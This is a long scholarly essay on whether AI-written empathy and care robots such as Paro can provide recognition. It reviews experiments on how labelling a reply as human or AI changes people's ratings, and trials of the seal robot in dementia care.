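The averages come from *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean-language statistics course that reanalyses data from 455 of the participants. The four middle figures are estimates based on those averages and the differences between the groups.

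Each row shows the label effect, which is the change in a reply's rating when only its stated source changes. People rated a reply about 0.7 points lower when they were told an AI wrote it, whoever had really written it. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who thought a human wrote the reply had about a 64% chance of feeling more heard than one who thought an AI did. Each column shows the effect of the words, with the AI's replies scoring about 0.6 points higher than the human ones under either label.

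In Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Empathy*, Wakslak says that the two effects "essentially cancel each other out". People who knew their reply came from an AI felt about as heard as people who knew theirs came from a human. The small difference could be due to chance, although the experiment could not rule out a disadvantage for the AI of about a third of a standard deviation.

Bing Chat probably did better because it spent more of its reply on emotional support. Other people who rated the replies found that the human writers had offered more practical suggestions, which someone who has just lost a job may not want to hear. Bing Chat also estimated how sad and afraid people were more accurately than the human writers did. But those writers were untrained strangers, so a friend or an experienced nurse might have done better. Bing Chat is also an old system, and a current model might write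 better replies.

Believing that an AI had written the reply lowered people's ratings of its accuracy by only 0.3 points, but lowered their sense of connection to whoever had replied by 0.9. They still mostly thought the reply had described their situation correctly. Someone who thinks that recognition matters would expect this pattern, since recognition comes from the author and a summary can be accurate without it.

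### A comparison with crisis volunteers

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared AI with people who had more training. In four experiments, 556 participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a human. In the last two experiments, the human writers were volunteers from a crisis line in Toronto.

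When participants did not know who had written each reply, they rated the AI's replies 0.83 points more compassionate than the volunteers' on a five-point scale. When they did know, the AI's lead shrank to 0.38 points. They also judged the AI's reply better 74% of the time when they did not know the author and 62% of the time when they did.

So labelling a reply as machine-written does not always cancel the advantage of its wording. But the participants were reading replies to someone else's troubles, and could admire a reply without finding out whether it would comfort them. The volunteers were also replying in writing, whereas they normally talk to callers on the telephone, where they can ask a question, wait, or let someone cry. In writing, they did no better than ordinary people whom the researchers had selected for their compassionate replies.

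### One reply, two stated authors

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed differences in wording by having an AI write every reply. Across nine studies, 6,282 people described something emotional that had happened to them, and the researchers told some of them that a human had written the reply they received. Those people found the replies more empathic and supportive than the others did, and reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The effect appeared with short and long replies, with different delays, and with several language models.

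Rubin and colleagues distinguish three parts of empathy: understanding someone, feeling with them and caring about them. The label effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feelings and care, probably because people can more easily accept that a machine understands why they are upset than that it is upset for them. This complicates Ovsyannikova and colleagues' results, in which the AI had its largest lead over the crisis volunteers on ratings of how caring the replies were. Machines seem to be especially good at writing caring replies, which are among those that people value less when they know a machine wrote them.

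Some participants suspected, without prompting, that an AI had helped write their "human" reply, and they found the reply less empathic and supportive. An AI had in fact written all of it. But the researchers did not assign suspicion at random, so it may be a result of the low ratings as well as a cause. Someone who finds a reply cold may conclude that a machine was involved.

The effect also occurs with medical advice. In the first experiment of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people read advice that supposedly came from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. They rated the same advice as more empathic when they thought a human alone had written it, though the difference was fairly small (0.27 standard deviations). Advice described as coming from a human working with an AI was rated no more empathic than advice described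 as coming from an AI alone. Having a nurse check every automated message may therefore make a hospital's care safer and give patients someone answerable, without making them feel any more cared for.

Many participants in Rubin and colleagues' research were also willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot could have answered at once, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. Nautilus reports that 40% were willing to wait up to two years, and that those who chose a human said they wanted someone who could truly understand them.

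A reply that arrives after two years can't help someone get through a bad week. If people meant it when they said they would wait that long for a human reply, they wanted something besides relief, perhaps for another person to know what had happened to them. But it is easy to tell a researcher that you would wait, and a woman who can't sleep for worry might say so in a survey and still open a chatbot at two in the morning.

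### Choosing humans but preferring the machine's replies

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who would reply, but in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), the participants decided. In the first three studies, they imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a card from a pile marked "human" or a pile marked "AI" and read a reply that actually came from that source.

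In the fourth study, participants each described six situations from their own lives for which they would appreciate an empathetic reply, and chose a human or an AI to answer each one. They knew that they would later receive real replies to two of them. The researchers then picked one situation for which the participant had chosen a human and one for which the participant had chosen an AI. A stranger recruited online wrote the human reply, and GPT-4o wrote the other. Participants who had always chosen the same source received only one reply.

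| Study | Participants | Situations | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults | Imagined | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Imagined | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 students | Imagined, with better human replies | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 adults | Their own | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The last column shows ratings of the reply's overall quality in the first study and of feeling heard in the others. In all four studies, people chose humans more often but rated the AI's replies higher. Wenger and colleagues call this the AI empathy choice paradox.

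The preference for humans was modest. In the fourth study, 48% of people mostly chose a human, 26% mostly chose the AI, and the rest chose each equally often. The AI's lead was much smaller in the third study, where the human replies came from crisis volunteers and people selected for writing well. Much of its lead in the first two studies may therefore be because the human replies were ordinary.

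Wenger and colleagues' ratings are harder to interpret than those in Yin, Jia and Wakslak's experiment because people rated only the sources they had chosen. Suppose humans and AI are equally good, but any reply about a minor setback scores 6 and any reply about a bereavement scores 4. Someone who takes setbacks to the AI and bereavements to humans will rate the AI 6 and humans 4 on average. Wenger and colleagues compared each person's ratings of the two sources, which allows for some people giving higher marks than others but does not by itself solve this problem. When Yin, Jia and Wakslak assigned the sources at random, correctly labelled AI replies did no better than correctly labelled human ones. Either the newer model or letting people choose may explain the difference between the two experiments.

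These results need not contradict each other. People may choose a human because they want a human to respond, yet honestly report that the machine wrote the warmer reply, just as a grandmother may prefer her grandson's clumsy birthday poem to one from a shop while admitting that the shop's is better. The AI did not reliably beat good human writers on how authentic the replies felt or how connected people felt to whoever had replied.

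Critics of empathic AI often argue that human sympathy is valuable because it takes effort. In all four studies, people felt more heard when they thought a reply had taken more effort, and in the second and third this link was clearly stronger for human replies. Oddly, they also thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. Perhaps they were judging how much effort a person would have needed to write the same reply, or perhaps a long, attentive reply looks like hard work even to someone who knows a computer produced it in seconds.

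A hedonist would give more weight to the ratings, because they are closer to how people felt. On a desire theory, the choices matter too, because they are evidence of what people wanted. But some people may choose a human because they want recognition, which a machine's reply does not give them even if it is better written. Others may choose a human only because they expect a better reply, in which case they are often mistaken and might choose differently if they knew.

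### Empathy as a sign of what someone will do

The psychologist Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, proposes an explanation for the label effect in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026). Perry suggests that genuine empathy leads people to revise their expectations about how close someone is to them and how committed that person will be in future. Empathy does this less well when it takes little effort or becomes automatic, or when people have something else produce it for them.

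Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a new colleague would help you if you fell ill. Among people who would help, 80% write a thoughtful message when a colleague's father dies, compared with 20% of people who wouldn't. If your colleague writes to you after your father's death, the chance that she would help you rises to 80%.

Now suppose anyone can get an AI to write such a message, so 70% of the unhelpful people send one too. The same message from your colleague then raises the chance that they would help to only about 53%. If a chatbot sends a kind reply to everybody, its reply is no evidence about who would help, so the chance stays at 50%.

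Perry's account explains why the same words can be worth less from a machine, and why people object when they think a human used AI to write a reply, even if the human agreed with every word. The gambler who confesses to his brother needs evidence about how people will treat him, and Perry's account extends this to sympathy in general. It also implies a further harm from empathic AI, because patients who come to suspect that machines draft their nurses' messages may take less comfort from messages the nurses wrote themselves.

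Perry's account explains friendship better than it explains these experiments. An AI wrote all the replies in Rubin and colleagues' studies, and even participants who believed a human wrote them had no reason to expect to meet that person. The replies therefore gave them little evidence of anyone's future commitment. Perhaps people respond to signs of commitment out of habit, just as they may feel anxious during a horror film while knowing they are safe. Researchers could test Perry's account by telling some participants that they will meet whoever wrote the reply. If Perry is right, believing that the writer is human should make a bigger difference to those participants.

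A patient does not usually expect lasting closeness from a nurse either. But she may take the nurse's concern as a sign that somebody will act if she gets worse. If so, a hospital could provide much of what that concern normally predicts by making sure somebody does act, and telling her how they will. Perry's account gives less reason to think that she needs the nurse to feel concern for anything other than evidence that somebody will act.

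### Is it just prejudice?

In the article about Yin and Wakslak's research, Yin calls the label effect a bias and says of AI's replies, "It's useful, but they don't like it." Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) take a similar view in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to an earlier article by Perry. They argue that attitudes to artificial empathy can change, and that the value of empathy does not depend only on the recipient's attitude. Some people distrust psychologists and avoid therapy that would help them, but this does not make therapy worthless.

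There is some evidence that people's reactions to an AI depend on how much they like it and what they believe about its motives. In Yin, Jia and Wakslak's data, believing that an AI had written the response lowered ratings by 0.9 points among people who were neutral about Bing Chat. The drop shrank by about 0.4 for each extra point of liking on a scale from -3 to 3, so it had almost vanished among people who scored 2. Tagesson and Stenseke also cite an experiment in which participants who were told that an AI had caring motives rated it more empathetic than did those who were told it was manipulative or had no motives.

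But a belief that can change isn't necessarily a prejudice. If the AI had no motives, the people who came to think it cared were wrong. And people who like Bing Chat may mind less whether anyone is behind a reply. That difference in what people want would not make those who do mind mistaken.

Two cases help distinguish prejudice from a reasonable preference. A wine critic who rates a wine's taste lower after seeing a supermarket label has made a mistake, because the label does not change the wine. A football fan who learns that a machine printed the autograph on her shirt may value the shirt less without making a mistake, because she wanted something the player had signed.

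Some questions in these experiments are about the reply itself, such as whether it summarises someone's troubles accurately. Accuracy does not depend on who wrote the reply, so marking it down for having an AI author looks like prejudice. Other questions are about whether the author cared, which does depend on who the author is. A recipient who believes that machines cannot care has good reason to feel less cared for when she learns that a machine wrote to her.

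People are probably responding both to the absence of a carer and to a general distrust of machines. The AI label affected how connected people felt more than how accurate they found the reply, and it had more effect on replies about sharing feelings and caring, as we would expect if people were responding sensibly to the absence of a carer. But when people thought an AI was involved in the medical advice, they rated it about as much lower for reliability as for empathy. That looks like a general distrust of machines, though it could also be reasonable caution from people who had heard that chatbots sometimes invent facts.

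If the label effect is mostly prejudice, it should shrink as people get used to good AI replies, and a hospital might reasonably wait for that. If it is mostly a sensible response to the absence of a carer, familiarity alone should not remove it, unless people come to believe that machines care or stop minding whether anyone does. A smaller effect in ten years might therefore mean that people had overcome a prejudice or, as Wagner fears, that they had come to expect less.

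### Sympathy as a placebo

*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) compares empathic AI with placebos. Patients often feel better after taking a pill with no active drug, partly because they expect to. People may likewise feel better after a kind message from a machine that has no concern for them, because they believe, or half believe, that somebody is concerned.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak's experiment on feeling heard used a design that placebo researchers sometimes use, in which people drink either coffee or decaffeinated coffee and half of each group is told that they have the other drink. This separates the effect of caffeine from the effect of believing one has had it. In the experiment, believing that a human had written the response raised ratings by about 0.7 points, even when a machine had written it.

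In some trials, patients have reported improvement even when doctors told them their pills were placebos. People seem to respond similarly to chatbots. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 47-year-old man who had used ChatGPT for support knew that he was not talking to a human but said, "I felt cared for and listened to". Yin, Jia and Wakslak's participants rated AI replies about 5.4 out of 7 on average, even when they knew that AI had written them.

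The placebo comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, though. A sugar pill contains nothing that acts on the illness, whereas a chatbot's reply responds to what the person wrote. It may name a fear they only hinted at, or point out that they are not to blame. These words can help whether or not anybody means them, just as a good self-help book can help a reader its author never met. So the reply works as a placebo only where its effect depends on the idea that somebody cares.

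To get the highest score in the table, 6.1, a hospital would have to deceive patients by giving them AI replies and saying that a person had written them. If it tells the truth, it can expect about 5.4 from AI and 5.5 from untrained humans, so it has little reason to prefer either on those figures.

### Feeling recognised and being recognised

Two cells of the table are especially important for the dispute about recognition. People who received an AI reply but believed it came from a human felt the most heard, averaging about 6.1, even though no one had read their story and written back. The least heard, at about 4.8, were people who believed their reply came from an AI when another person had in fact read what they said and tried to make them feel understood.

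The human writers may not have recognised anyone in the full sense, since they were paid strangers and some may have written their replies with little attention. But they could recognise the people they wrote to, and Bing Chat presumably could not. If people could reliably sense recognition, those who received human replies should have done better under either label, but they did worse.

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues had German students exchange answers to a series of questions with a partner for about 15 minutes, then measured closeness on a nine-point scale. Among students who answered personal questions and believed their partner was human, those paired with an AI felt closer to their partner (4.48) than those paired with a human did (3.85).

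The AI, Google's PaLM 2, had invented six fictional students and answered the questions as them. Its answers disclosed more about the self, feelings and other people than the human answers did, and the students taking part felt closer to partners who disclosed more. Some of them therefore came to feel close to a person who did not exist. The human partners had written their answers in a laboratory before the experiment began and never saw what the students wrote. On average, the students felt closer to their partner afterwards than before, even though no partner was responding to them.

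Students who believed their partner was an AI also felt closer to it by the end, but less close than the others (3.72 against 4.17). As in the other experiments, people's beliefs about their partner changed how they felt.

People can therefore feel recognised when they aren't, or be recognised without feeling it. Similarly, a family may feel safe with a broken smoke alarm, while their neighbours feel unsafe with a working one.

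These results weaken some of the evidence that recognition matters. Beach and colleagues suggested that patients can tell when a doctor values them. Perhaps they can in person and over several visits, but in these written exchanges people could not reliably tell whether a person was answering. Critics of machine care therefore cannot assume that patients will notice when recognition is missing, or treat a patient's feeling of being ignored as proof that nobody listened.

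People rated identical replies differently depending on who they thought had written them, and many would rather wait for a human's reply than get a machine's immediately. They seem to want someone to respond to them, not just the words. On a desire theory, getting this would benefit them, but the participants who wrongly believed a human had written their reply did not get it, even though they felt better than everyone else.

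The results suggest that a machine can make people feel about as heard as a stranger can, without lying to them. This supports the outcome-focused view, but the results also raise a difficulty for it. A hedonist who looks only at the ratings has to say that the deceived participants received the best replies of all. He can add that the deception might upset them later or make them trust real sympathy less. But if they never find out and it has no other effects, he has to accept that nothing was wrong with their situation, as he does in the much more dramatic case of the experience machine.

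Tagesson and Stenseke, who defend artificial empathy, point out that a parent's empathy for a child can be valuable whether or not the child believes in it. If so, the value of empathy doesn't depend only on how it makes the recipient feel. Someone who accepts this can say that the label effect doesn't prove that AI's replies are worth less, but they also can't treat high ratings as proof that nothing is missing from those replies.

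No experiment of this kind could settle how much actual recognition is worth. To isolate it, researchers would have to give two people the same words under the same label, one message written and meant by a person and the other produced by a machine. The recipients would have no reason to feel differently. A difference could appear only later, for instance if one of them wrote back after a month and found that someone remembered her. Longer experiments could measure that difference, as long as the machine had no access to her earlier message. If it did, its reply would presumably reflect what she had written before, and Kreitmair would still say that nobody had recognised her.

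## What if the person cannot tell the difference or cannot respond in kind?

A patient who writes back after a month may find out whether anyone remembers her, but a woman with advanced dementia may not remember writing, or know whether a nurse or a machine has just spoken to her. Critics of machine care have to explain what recognition gives someone who may not notice it, and its defenders need a way to know that a calm resident lacks nothing when she cannot tell them.

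### Does recognition have to go both ways?

Kreitmair holds that recognition is mutual, but some patients may be unable to see anyone else as a subject. She says this does not make them objects, but they may not be full subjects in the sense recognition requires. Recognition does not seem essential to a good clinical encounter for them, so her argument does not show whether it is acceptable to give them empathic AI.

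She is candid about this, but it is awkward. Her argument applies to Mrs Miller, who can argue with her cardiologist, but not to a woman who cannot object when people ignore her. Most of us would expect the second woman to need its protection more.

*Ten forms of recognition and misrecognition in long-term care for older people* (Laitinen and Pirhonen, 2018) describes a strict conception of recognition with a similar result. On this conception, a nurse recognises a resident only if the resident understands that the nurse is recognising them, regards the nurse as competent to do so, and values the recognition. That could exclude most people in Finnish sheltered homes, where cognitive impairment is the most common reason for getting a place. Laitinen and Pirhonen therefore also accept one-sided recognition, or adequate regard.

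On one view, being a human person is enough to warrant recognition, whatever someone's abilities. The ability to make decisions comes in degrees, and so does the right to have others follow those decisions, but dignity does not. A woman who spits out her pills may be refusing treatment or may dislike the taste. If she can no longer weigh the decision, getting her to take them can be a way of taking responsibility for her.

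Laitinen and Pirhonen treat human equality as a basic premise of modern morality and do not argue for it, so they will not persuade anyone who thinks moral standing depends on mental abilities. But people who accept the premise can say the woman is owed recognition even if she will never return it.

### Recognition in the daily routine

Laitinen and Pirhonen's ten forms of recognition are more specific than Honneth's three. Two concern a resident's existence and her being irreplaceable, four what she shares with everyone, and four what sets her apart. Most of the examples below come from care homes that Laitinen and Pirhonen know or have studied.

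| What staff should recognise | How they can fail |
|---|---|
| That she is there | Nurses chat to each other while changing a bedridden woman, as if she were absent |
| That nobody could replace her | Staff refer to her by her room and bed number |
| Her right to run her own life, as far as she can | Staff wake everyone soon after seven because that is when the shift starts |
| Her voice | People speak to her companion instead of to her |
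| What she contributes | Nobody gives her anything useful to do |
| The individual behind the role of "resident" | Staff give her the standard mug, although she drinks only from a glass |
| Her identity | Staff know a retired engine driver and folk dancer only as the man in room 246 |

The other three forms are freedom from humiliation, a fair share of care, and an appreciation of old age itself.

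One woman in a care home could not speak to the nurses. Her daughter had told them many times that she liked to see what she was drinking, but they usually brought her drink in a red plastic mug, and she left it. Good records would have solved this. But records could not replace what a retired florist had in another home, where she looked after all the plants, indoors and out. She saved the staff work, and they felt grateful to her, which a robot could say but not feel.

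In a third case, four women with cognitive impairments sat round a table talking. They took turns, nodded and made agreeable noises, but each was talking about something different, and the topics kept changing. They clearly enjoyed it. Each was also giving something to the others, by listening or at least by letting them have a turn. This weakens the argument a defender of machines could make, that a talking robot might have done just as well because nobody needed to understand anyone.

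### What residents give back

In *Care and design*, Foley, Pantidi and McCarthy (2019) looked for this kind of giving in an Irish care home with 85 residents, about 80% of whom had dementia or another cognitive impairment. A researcher spent one day a week there for two years, taking notes and helping with baking, music and crafts.

The researcher met a resident called Maura, who was rocking back and forth, gripping her trousers and repeating that "they" wouldn't know where she was. The researcher stayed and admired her scarf. Maura calmed down, ran her hands over it and said her daughter had bought it. When the researcher took her hand to say goodbye, Maura smiled and held on for a long time.

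Other residents looked after the researcher. One poured herself a glass of water, offered the researcher one too, and told her to sit down while drinking it. Carol rarely let anyone paint her nails, but she invited the researcher to sit beside her and let her paint them. She described the afternoon as "Perfect Peace". By then she had forgotten baking the cakes that morning. Patricia worried that her mother, who had died, would not know where she was. Foley and colleagues point out that this worry, which staff could treat as memory loss, is also concern for another person.

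The researchers chose to use recognition theory before they analysed the notes, so they were likely to find recognition. The notes also record one researcher's impressions, and a resident can grip someone's hand without meaning much by it. All these residents could still speak, so we can learn less from the study about people who no longer respond to anyone.

Even so, it weakens Kreitmair's reason for setting these patients aside. She largely equates being a subject with being an autonomous agent, but a woman who could not consent to an operation may still notice that her visitor has nothing to drink. If seeing someone else as a subject requires only that, Kreitmair's argument covers more people with dementia than she claims.

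One failed visit supports the same conclusion. When the researcher brought music to a resident called Brid, Brid asked who had let her in, complained that people were always looking at her "like an animal in a zoo", and shouted at her to get out. The researcher left. Foley and colleagues count this as a failure of mutual recognition, since neither could respond positively to the other. But Brid was objecting to being treated as an exhibit, and the researcher accepted her demand to leave, which is close to a model case of respect in Darwall's terms.

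A robot could also have left when Brid shouted, but there would have been nobody to offer the glass of water to. Foley and colleagues complain that most technology for advanced dementia monitors people or manages their symptoms, which gives them few chances to do anything for others.

### Trials of a robot seal

Paro, the robot that researchers have tested most in dementia care, gives residents something to look after. It is modelled on a baby harp seal, weighs about as much as a newborn baby, and responds to touch and speech by moving its flippers, blinking and making seal noises.

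The largest trial, reported in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017), included 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. The researchers randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. Residents in the first group got Paro, a robotic seal, for 15 minutes three times a week for ten weeks. The second group got the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and the third carried on as usual. Research staff handed over the seal and left, so that their company would not affect the results. Other researchers coded videos of the residents without knowing about the other groups.

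The table gives the differences after ten weeks in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.6 is moderate.

| Outcome | Paro compared with the disabled seal | Paro compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | Not applicable |
| Talking to the seal | 0.29 more | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | No reliable difference | 0.20 more |
| Agitation, from videos | No reliable difference | 0.12 less |
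| Agitation, rated by care staff | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

The effect on agitation is tiny. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen resident with Paro had about a 53% chance of becoming calmer than one without it. The staff ratings are weak evidence either way, because many staff did not complete the forms.

Paro gave residents clearly more pleasure than the switched-off seal in the first week, but the difference had shrunk by the tenth. Moyle and colleagues found no lasting benefit five weeks after the sessions ended. They suggest that a soft toy may be enough where money is short, and say that Paro should not replace staff time.

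So Paro's responses held people's attention but did not reliably calm them more than a toy did. This is some evidence against the idea that as-if recognition is what comforts people with dementia, though Paro imitates a pet, not a nurse. The trial cannot show whether a person would have done better. Many residents without a seal were sitting, wandering, lying down or asleep, so usual care often meant that nobody was with them.

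A newer trial, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026), followed 85 people in six Japanese group homes for a month. Staff put Paro on a table in the common room for an hour, either once or three times a week. The burden that staff reported fell by 3.3 points more on a 60-point scale with three sessions a week than with one. Residents' symptoms also improved more, but that difference could be due to chance. The pandemic stopped the trial well short of its planned size.

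The staff who gave the ratings knew how often they had put Paro out, so they may have expected an improvement. One of the researchers works for the institute that developed Paro. If the main result is correct, Paro made life easier for the staff, which could help residents indirectly, but the result does not show that residents were better off.

Reviews of the wider research are more positive. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled social robots for facilitating social interactions in patients with dementia*, found that 15 of 16 studies reported more social interaction. Nine of the 16 only compared people before and after the robot intervention, and one of those nine had two participants. A British trial of robot cats and dogs, with 63 residents, found no significant effect on communication.

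Some of the extra interaction was between people. In a Norwegian study that Wang and colleagues include, residents talked to Paro less as the weeks passed but smiled and laughed more at one another. A robot may not be essential for this. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* describes a small study in which residents talked more to Paro than to a stuffed lion, but both groups interacted more with staff.

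Reviews disagree about who benefits most from Paro. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* reports that Paro seemed to help people with advanced dementia more, but *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study in which people with milder impairment and less agitation benefited more. So it is unclear whether Paro works best for the people least able to tell that it is a machine.

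Few studies have compared robots with human company, the comparison that matters most here. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, which covers 16 earlier reviews, found that they consistently compared robots with usual care. Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023), in *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*, gave 45 confused hospital patients two hour-long sessions with Paro, a robotic seal, and gave 42 others a research assistant's company instead. Their measures of pain and agitation can show whether a person soothes patients better than the robot does, but not whether equally calm patients have received equally good care.

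### Is a comforting seal a deception?

Critics also object that robots like Paro deceive people. They argue that the seal comforts a resident because she falsely believes it is alive or fond of her, and that the people who gave it to her are exploiting that belief. Her dementia makes this worse, they say, because she is unlikely to find out. Sparrow likewise considers it problematic to design objects that encourage people to think a robot recognises them.

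One reply is that comfort doesn't require a false belief. One resident may stroke the fur without wondering whether the seal is alive. Another may know it is a toy and talk to it anyway, as people talk to their cars. Only a third, who thinks it is a real seal and saves it some fish from lunch, is mistaken. Moyle and colleagues' results give the reply some support, since residents' blank expressions brightened about as much with the disabled seal as with the working one. Having something soft and heavy on one's lap can be comforting without any deception.

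This does not fully clear the designers of blame. According to Inoue and colleagues, Paro gradually becomes more affectionate towards the person who uses it, which suggests to her that it has grown fond of her. Trying to mislead someone can be wrong even if the attempt fails. But a teddy bear's smile suggests something similar, and few people accuse toymakers of lying.

Whether staff deceive a resident depends partly on what they say. A nurse who puts the seal on a woman's lap and says "he's missed you" is telling her something false, but she could ask "would you like the seal?" instead. Staff may not be able to ask a resident whether she thinks the seal is alive, but they can watch for behaviour that may suggest she does, such as fretting about feeding it or losing sleep because it is alone. In the Australian trial, a few residents became angry when someone took Paro away, but this doesn't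 show that they thought it was alive, since people can also be angry at losing a toy.

Human carers deceive people with dementia too. One resident, Patricia, calmed down only when staff told her that they had phoned her mother and that her mother wanted her to enjoy herself. When another resident was clutching her money and asking for the bus, a nurse told her it would not come until seven. Foley and colleagues find such lies hard to condemn, because taking the woman to the bus stop would have put her in danger. But they add that a lie can be a form of misrecognition if the carer underrates what the person can understand.

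The nurse may have lied *because* she took the woman's fear seriously, so a carer can recognise someone while deceiving her. A carer can also reconsider, as the researcher did after lying to Sheila, a distressed resident who kept begging to leave. She felt awful and began to question what she was doing. A care home that uses a robot needs somebody to do that questioning for the robot.

### Can someone who is calm be missing anything?

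Suppose an old woman peacefully strokes Paro every afternoon and would not notice if a volunteer took its place. Sparrow thinks the volunteer's recognition would still make her life go better, but anyone who accepts the experience requirement will disagree.

But someone who judges care by its outcomes can have other reasons to think something is missing. Calm is a poor measure of how someone is doing, especially someone who cannot describe her symptoms. A researcher in Foley and colleagues' study sat with a woman who kept saying she was dying. She relaxed when the researcher took her hand, and a trial might have recorded that as a success. Later she said her legs were sore. They were badly ulcerated and lying across each other, and she made a sound of relief when the researcher uncrossed them. A robotic seal might have calmed her just as well and left her legs as they were.

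Calm is also only part of feeling well. *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a review of care devices, counted 13 studies of whether Paro reduced problems such as agitation, but only seven that found significant benefits for well-being. A resident who has stopped shouting is easier to look after, but she may be content, exhausted or resigned. Even a hedonist should want to know which, and whether she would have been happier with a person's company.

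An experience can still matter after the person forgets it. Carol forgot baking the cakes, but she had still experienced that morning. If company gives a woman an hour's pleasure, a hedonist should count all of it, even if the woman has forgotten it by supper.

The question is harder for a desire theorist. Suppose the woman told her daughter ten years ago that she never wanted to end up talking to a machine, but now she reaches for the seal whenever she sees it. If her earlier wish still counts, the seal may make her life worse even though it visibly pleases her. If only her present wishes count, it doesn't. The dementia trials cannot settle which wishes count, because they measure only how participants respond at the time.

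If a volunteer would find no sore legs, give the resident no extra pleasure and fulfil none of her wishes, past or present, then only an objective list theory like Sparrow's implies that she is missing something. Real residents will seldom be in this position, so in practice someone can reject Sparrow's theory and still have good reasons to send the volunteer.

### Who has a complaint?

Recognition theory has a different difficulty in explaining who has wronged the woman with the seal. Paro has not wronged her if it isn't a subject. If recognition must be strictly mutual, it is hard to say even that she is owed it.

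Laitinen and Pirhonen give a better account. Nurses who talk over a bedridden man as though he were absent wrong him even if he is unaware of it, just as they would if they mocked him while he was under anaesthetic. Recognition theorists can therefore explain why the nurses should stop without relying on Sparrow's claim about well-being.

If a machine turned the man instead, there would be no nurse to ignore him. Any complaint would be about how the home came to leave him with the machine. Laitinen and Pirhonen argue that many people share responsibility for recognition. Nurses should know whom they are washing, relatives should tell nurses about the person, managers should build the routine around residents, and politicians should pay for it. Other residents share the responsibility too, since Laitinen and Pirhonen have heard some call their more impaired neighbours "zombies".

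The way a home introduces the robot can show whether the home has done its part. In the Australian trial, the researchers got formal consent from residents or their families, and also asked residents for their agreement before every session. In the Japanese trial, staff excluded anyone who seemed to dislike Paro. If a woman pushes the robot away and the home keeps putting it back on her lap, the home is ignoring one of the few decisions she can still make.

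A fair share of care is also one of the ten forms. Suppose a home has one volunteer, who spends every afternoon with the residents who can chat and will tell their families about it. The others get Paro, the robotic seal. The home may be treating everyone well if it has found that these residents prefer the seal to the volunteer's company. But if it chose the seal for them because they would never complain, it has given their needs less weight than other people's and has wronged them, even if they look peaceful.

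## Does it matter if the person prefers the machine or has no one else?

Some patients prefer a machine to a human carer. Others would prefer a person, but none is available. Kreitmair treats both cases as objections to her view that good care requires recognition. Most patients can say which they want, but a care home may have to guess whether a resident with advanced dementia would rather have a robotic seal or a volunteer.

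### Patients who would rather have the machine

Kreitmair accepts the preference objection for what she calls agreed-upon transactional encounters, such as booking an appointment, where the patient and the clinic both regard the exchange as business. But patients and clinics might come to see much more than booking appointments this way. For example, a man who has taken the same blood pressure tablets for 15 years may regard his annual review as business.

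She also considers patients who would choose a chatbot for almost everything. She thinks most clinical encounters need recognition whether or not the patient wants it, partly because, she claims, nobody can be accepted by something that cannot disapprove. She is therefore unsatisfied with the view that recognition matters only to patients who expect it, which would mean that these few people do get good care from a chatbot. She adds that anyone who believes a chatbot could replace a human in *all* clinical encounters is in bad faith.

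Jean-Paul Sartre used the term "bad faith" for a kind of self-deception, mostly in people who deny their own freedom. Kreitmair applies it to people who knowingly deceive themselves into believing that a mere object can do what only a free being can, such as recognise someone.

Few users are deceiving themselves. The 47-year-old man who felt cared for by ChatGPT also knew that it was not human. A widow may chat to a program at night because it settles her and still know that it is a program. Someone who judges care only by its outcomes may think that chatbots could replace clinicians everywhere because he believes recognition is unnecessary, which may be a mistake but isn't self-deception.

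The charge does fit a man who insists that his chatbot is only software but has stopped ringing his brother because the chatbot "understands" him better. Even then, Kreitmair has found a fault in the man's beliefs, and would need a further argument to show that the care he receives is bad.

### Sour grapes

A preference can be sincere and still be poor evidence of what is good for someone. In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster, whom Sparrow cites, wrote about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wishes to what they can get. The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Similarly, a care-home resident whose carers always hurry may stop hoping for conversation and say truthfully that she would be just as happy with a robot.

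Sparrow gives more weight to choice than his story of the robot nursing home suggests. He accepts that people may prefer a robot to bathe them, or to help them stay in their own homes. Other people show respect by honouring that choice, even though the robot shows none. He considers this the most plausible argument for developing care robots, but thinks it is weaker than it looks.

People can choose only from the options they have. If a government spends its money on robotics instead of carers' wages, older people may in twenty years have to choose between a robot and no help. They will sensibly choose the robot, and most will probably be content with it. Officials could then cite their contentment as evidence that the policy was right. Sparrow warns that too much emphasis on older people's willingness to accept robots could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

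Sparrow also worries about who designs the options. An engineer who builds a robot to deliver meals to a resident's room, but not to take her to the dining hall, has made a decision about how she will spend her day. Sparrow contrasts the officials, wealthy companies and engineers at elite universities who make such decisions with the socially isolated older people who live with the results. He would not be surprised if the older people's aims counted for less.

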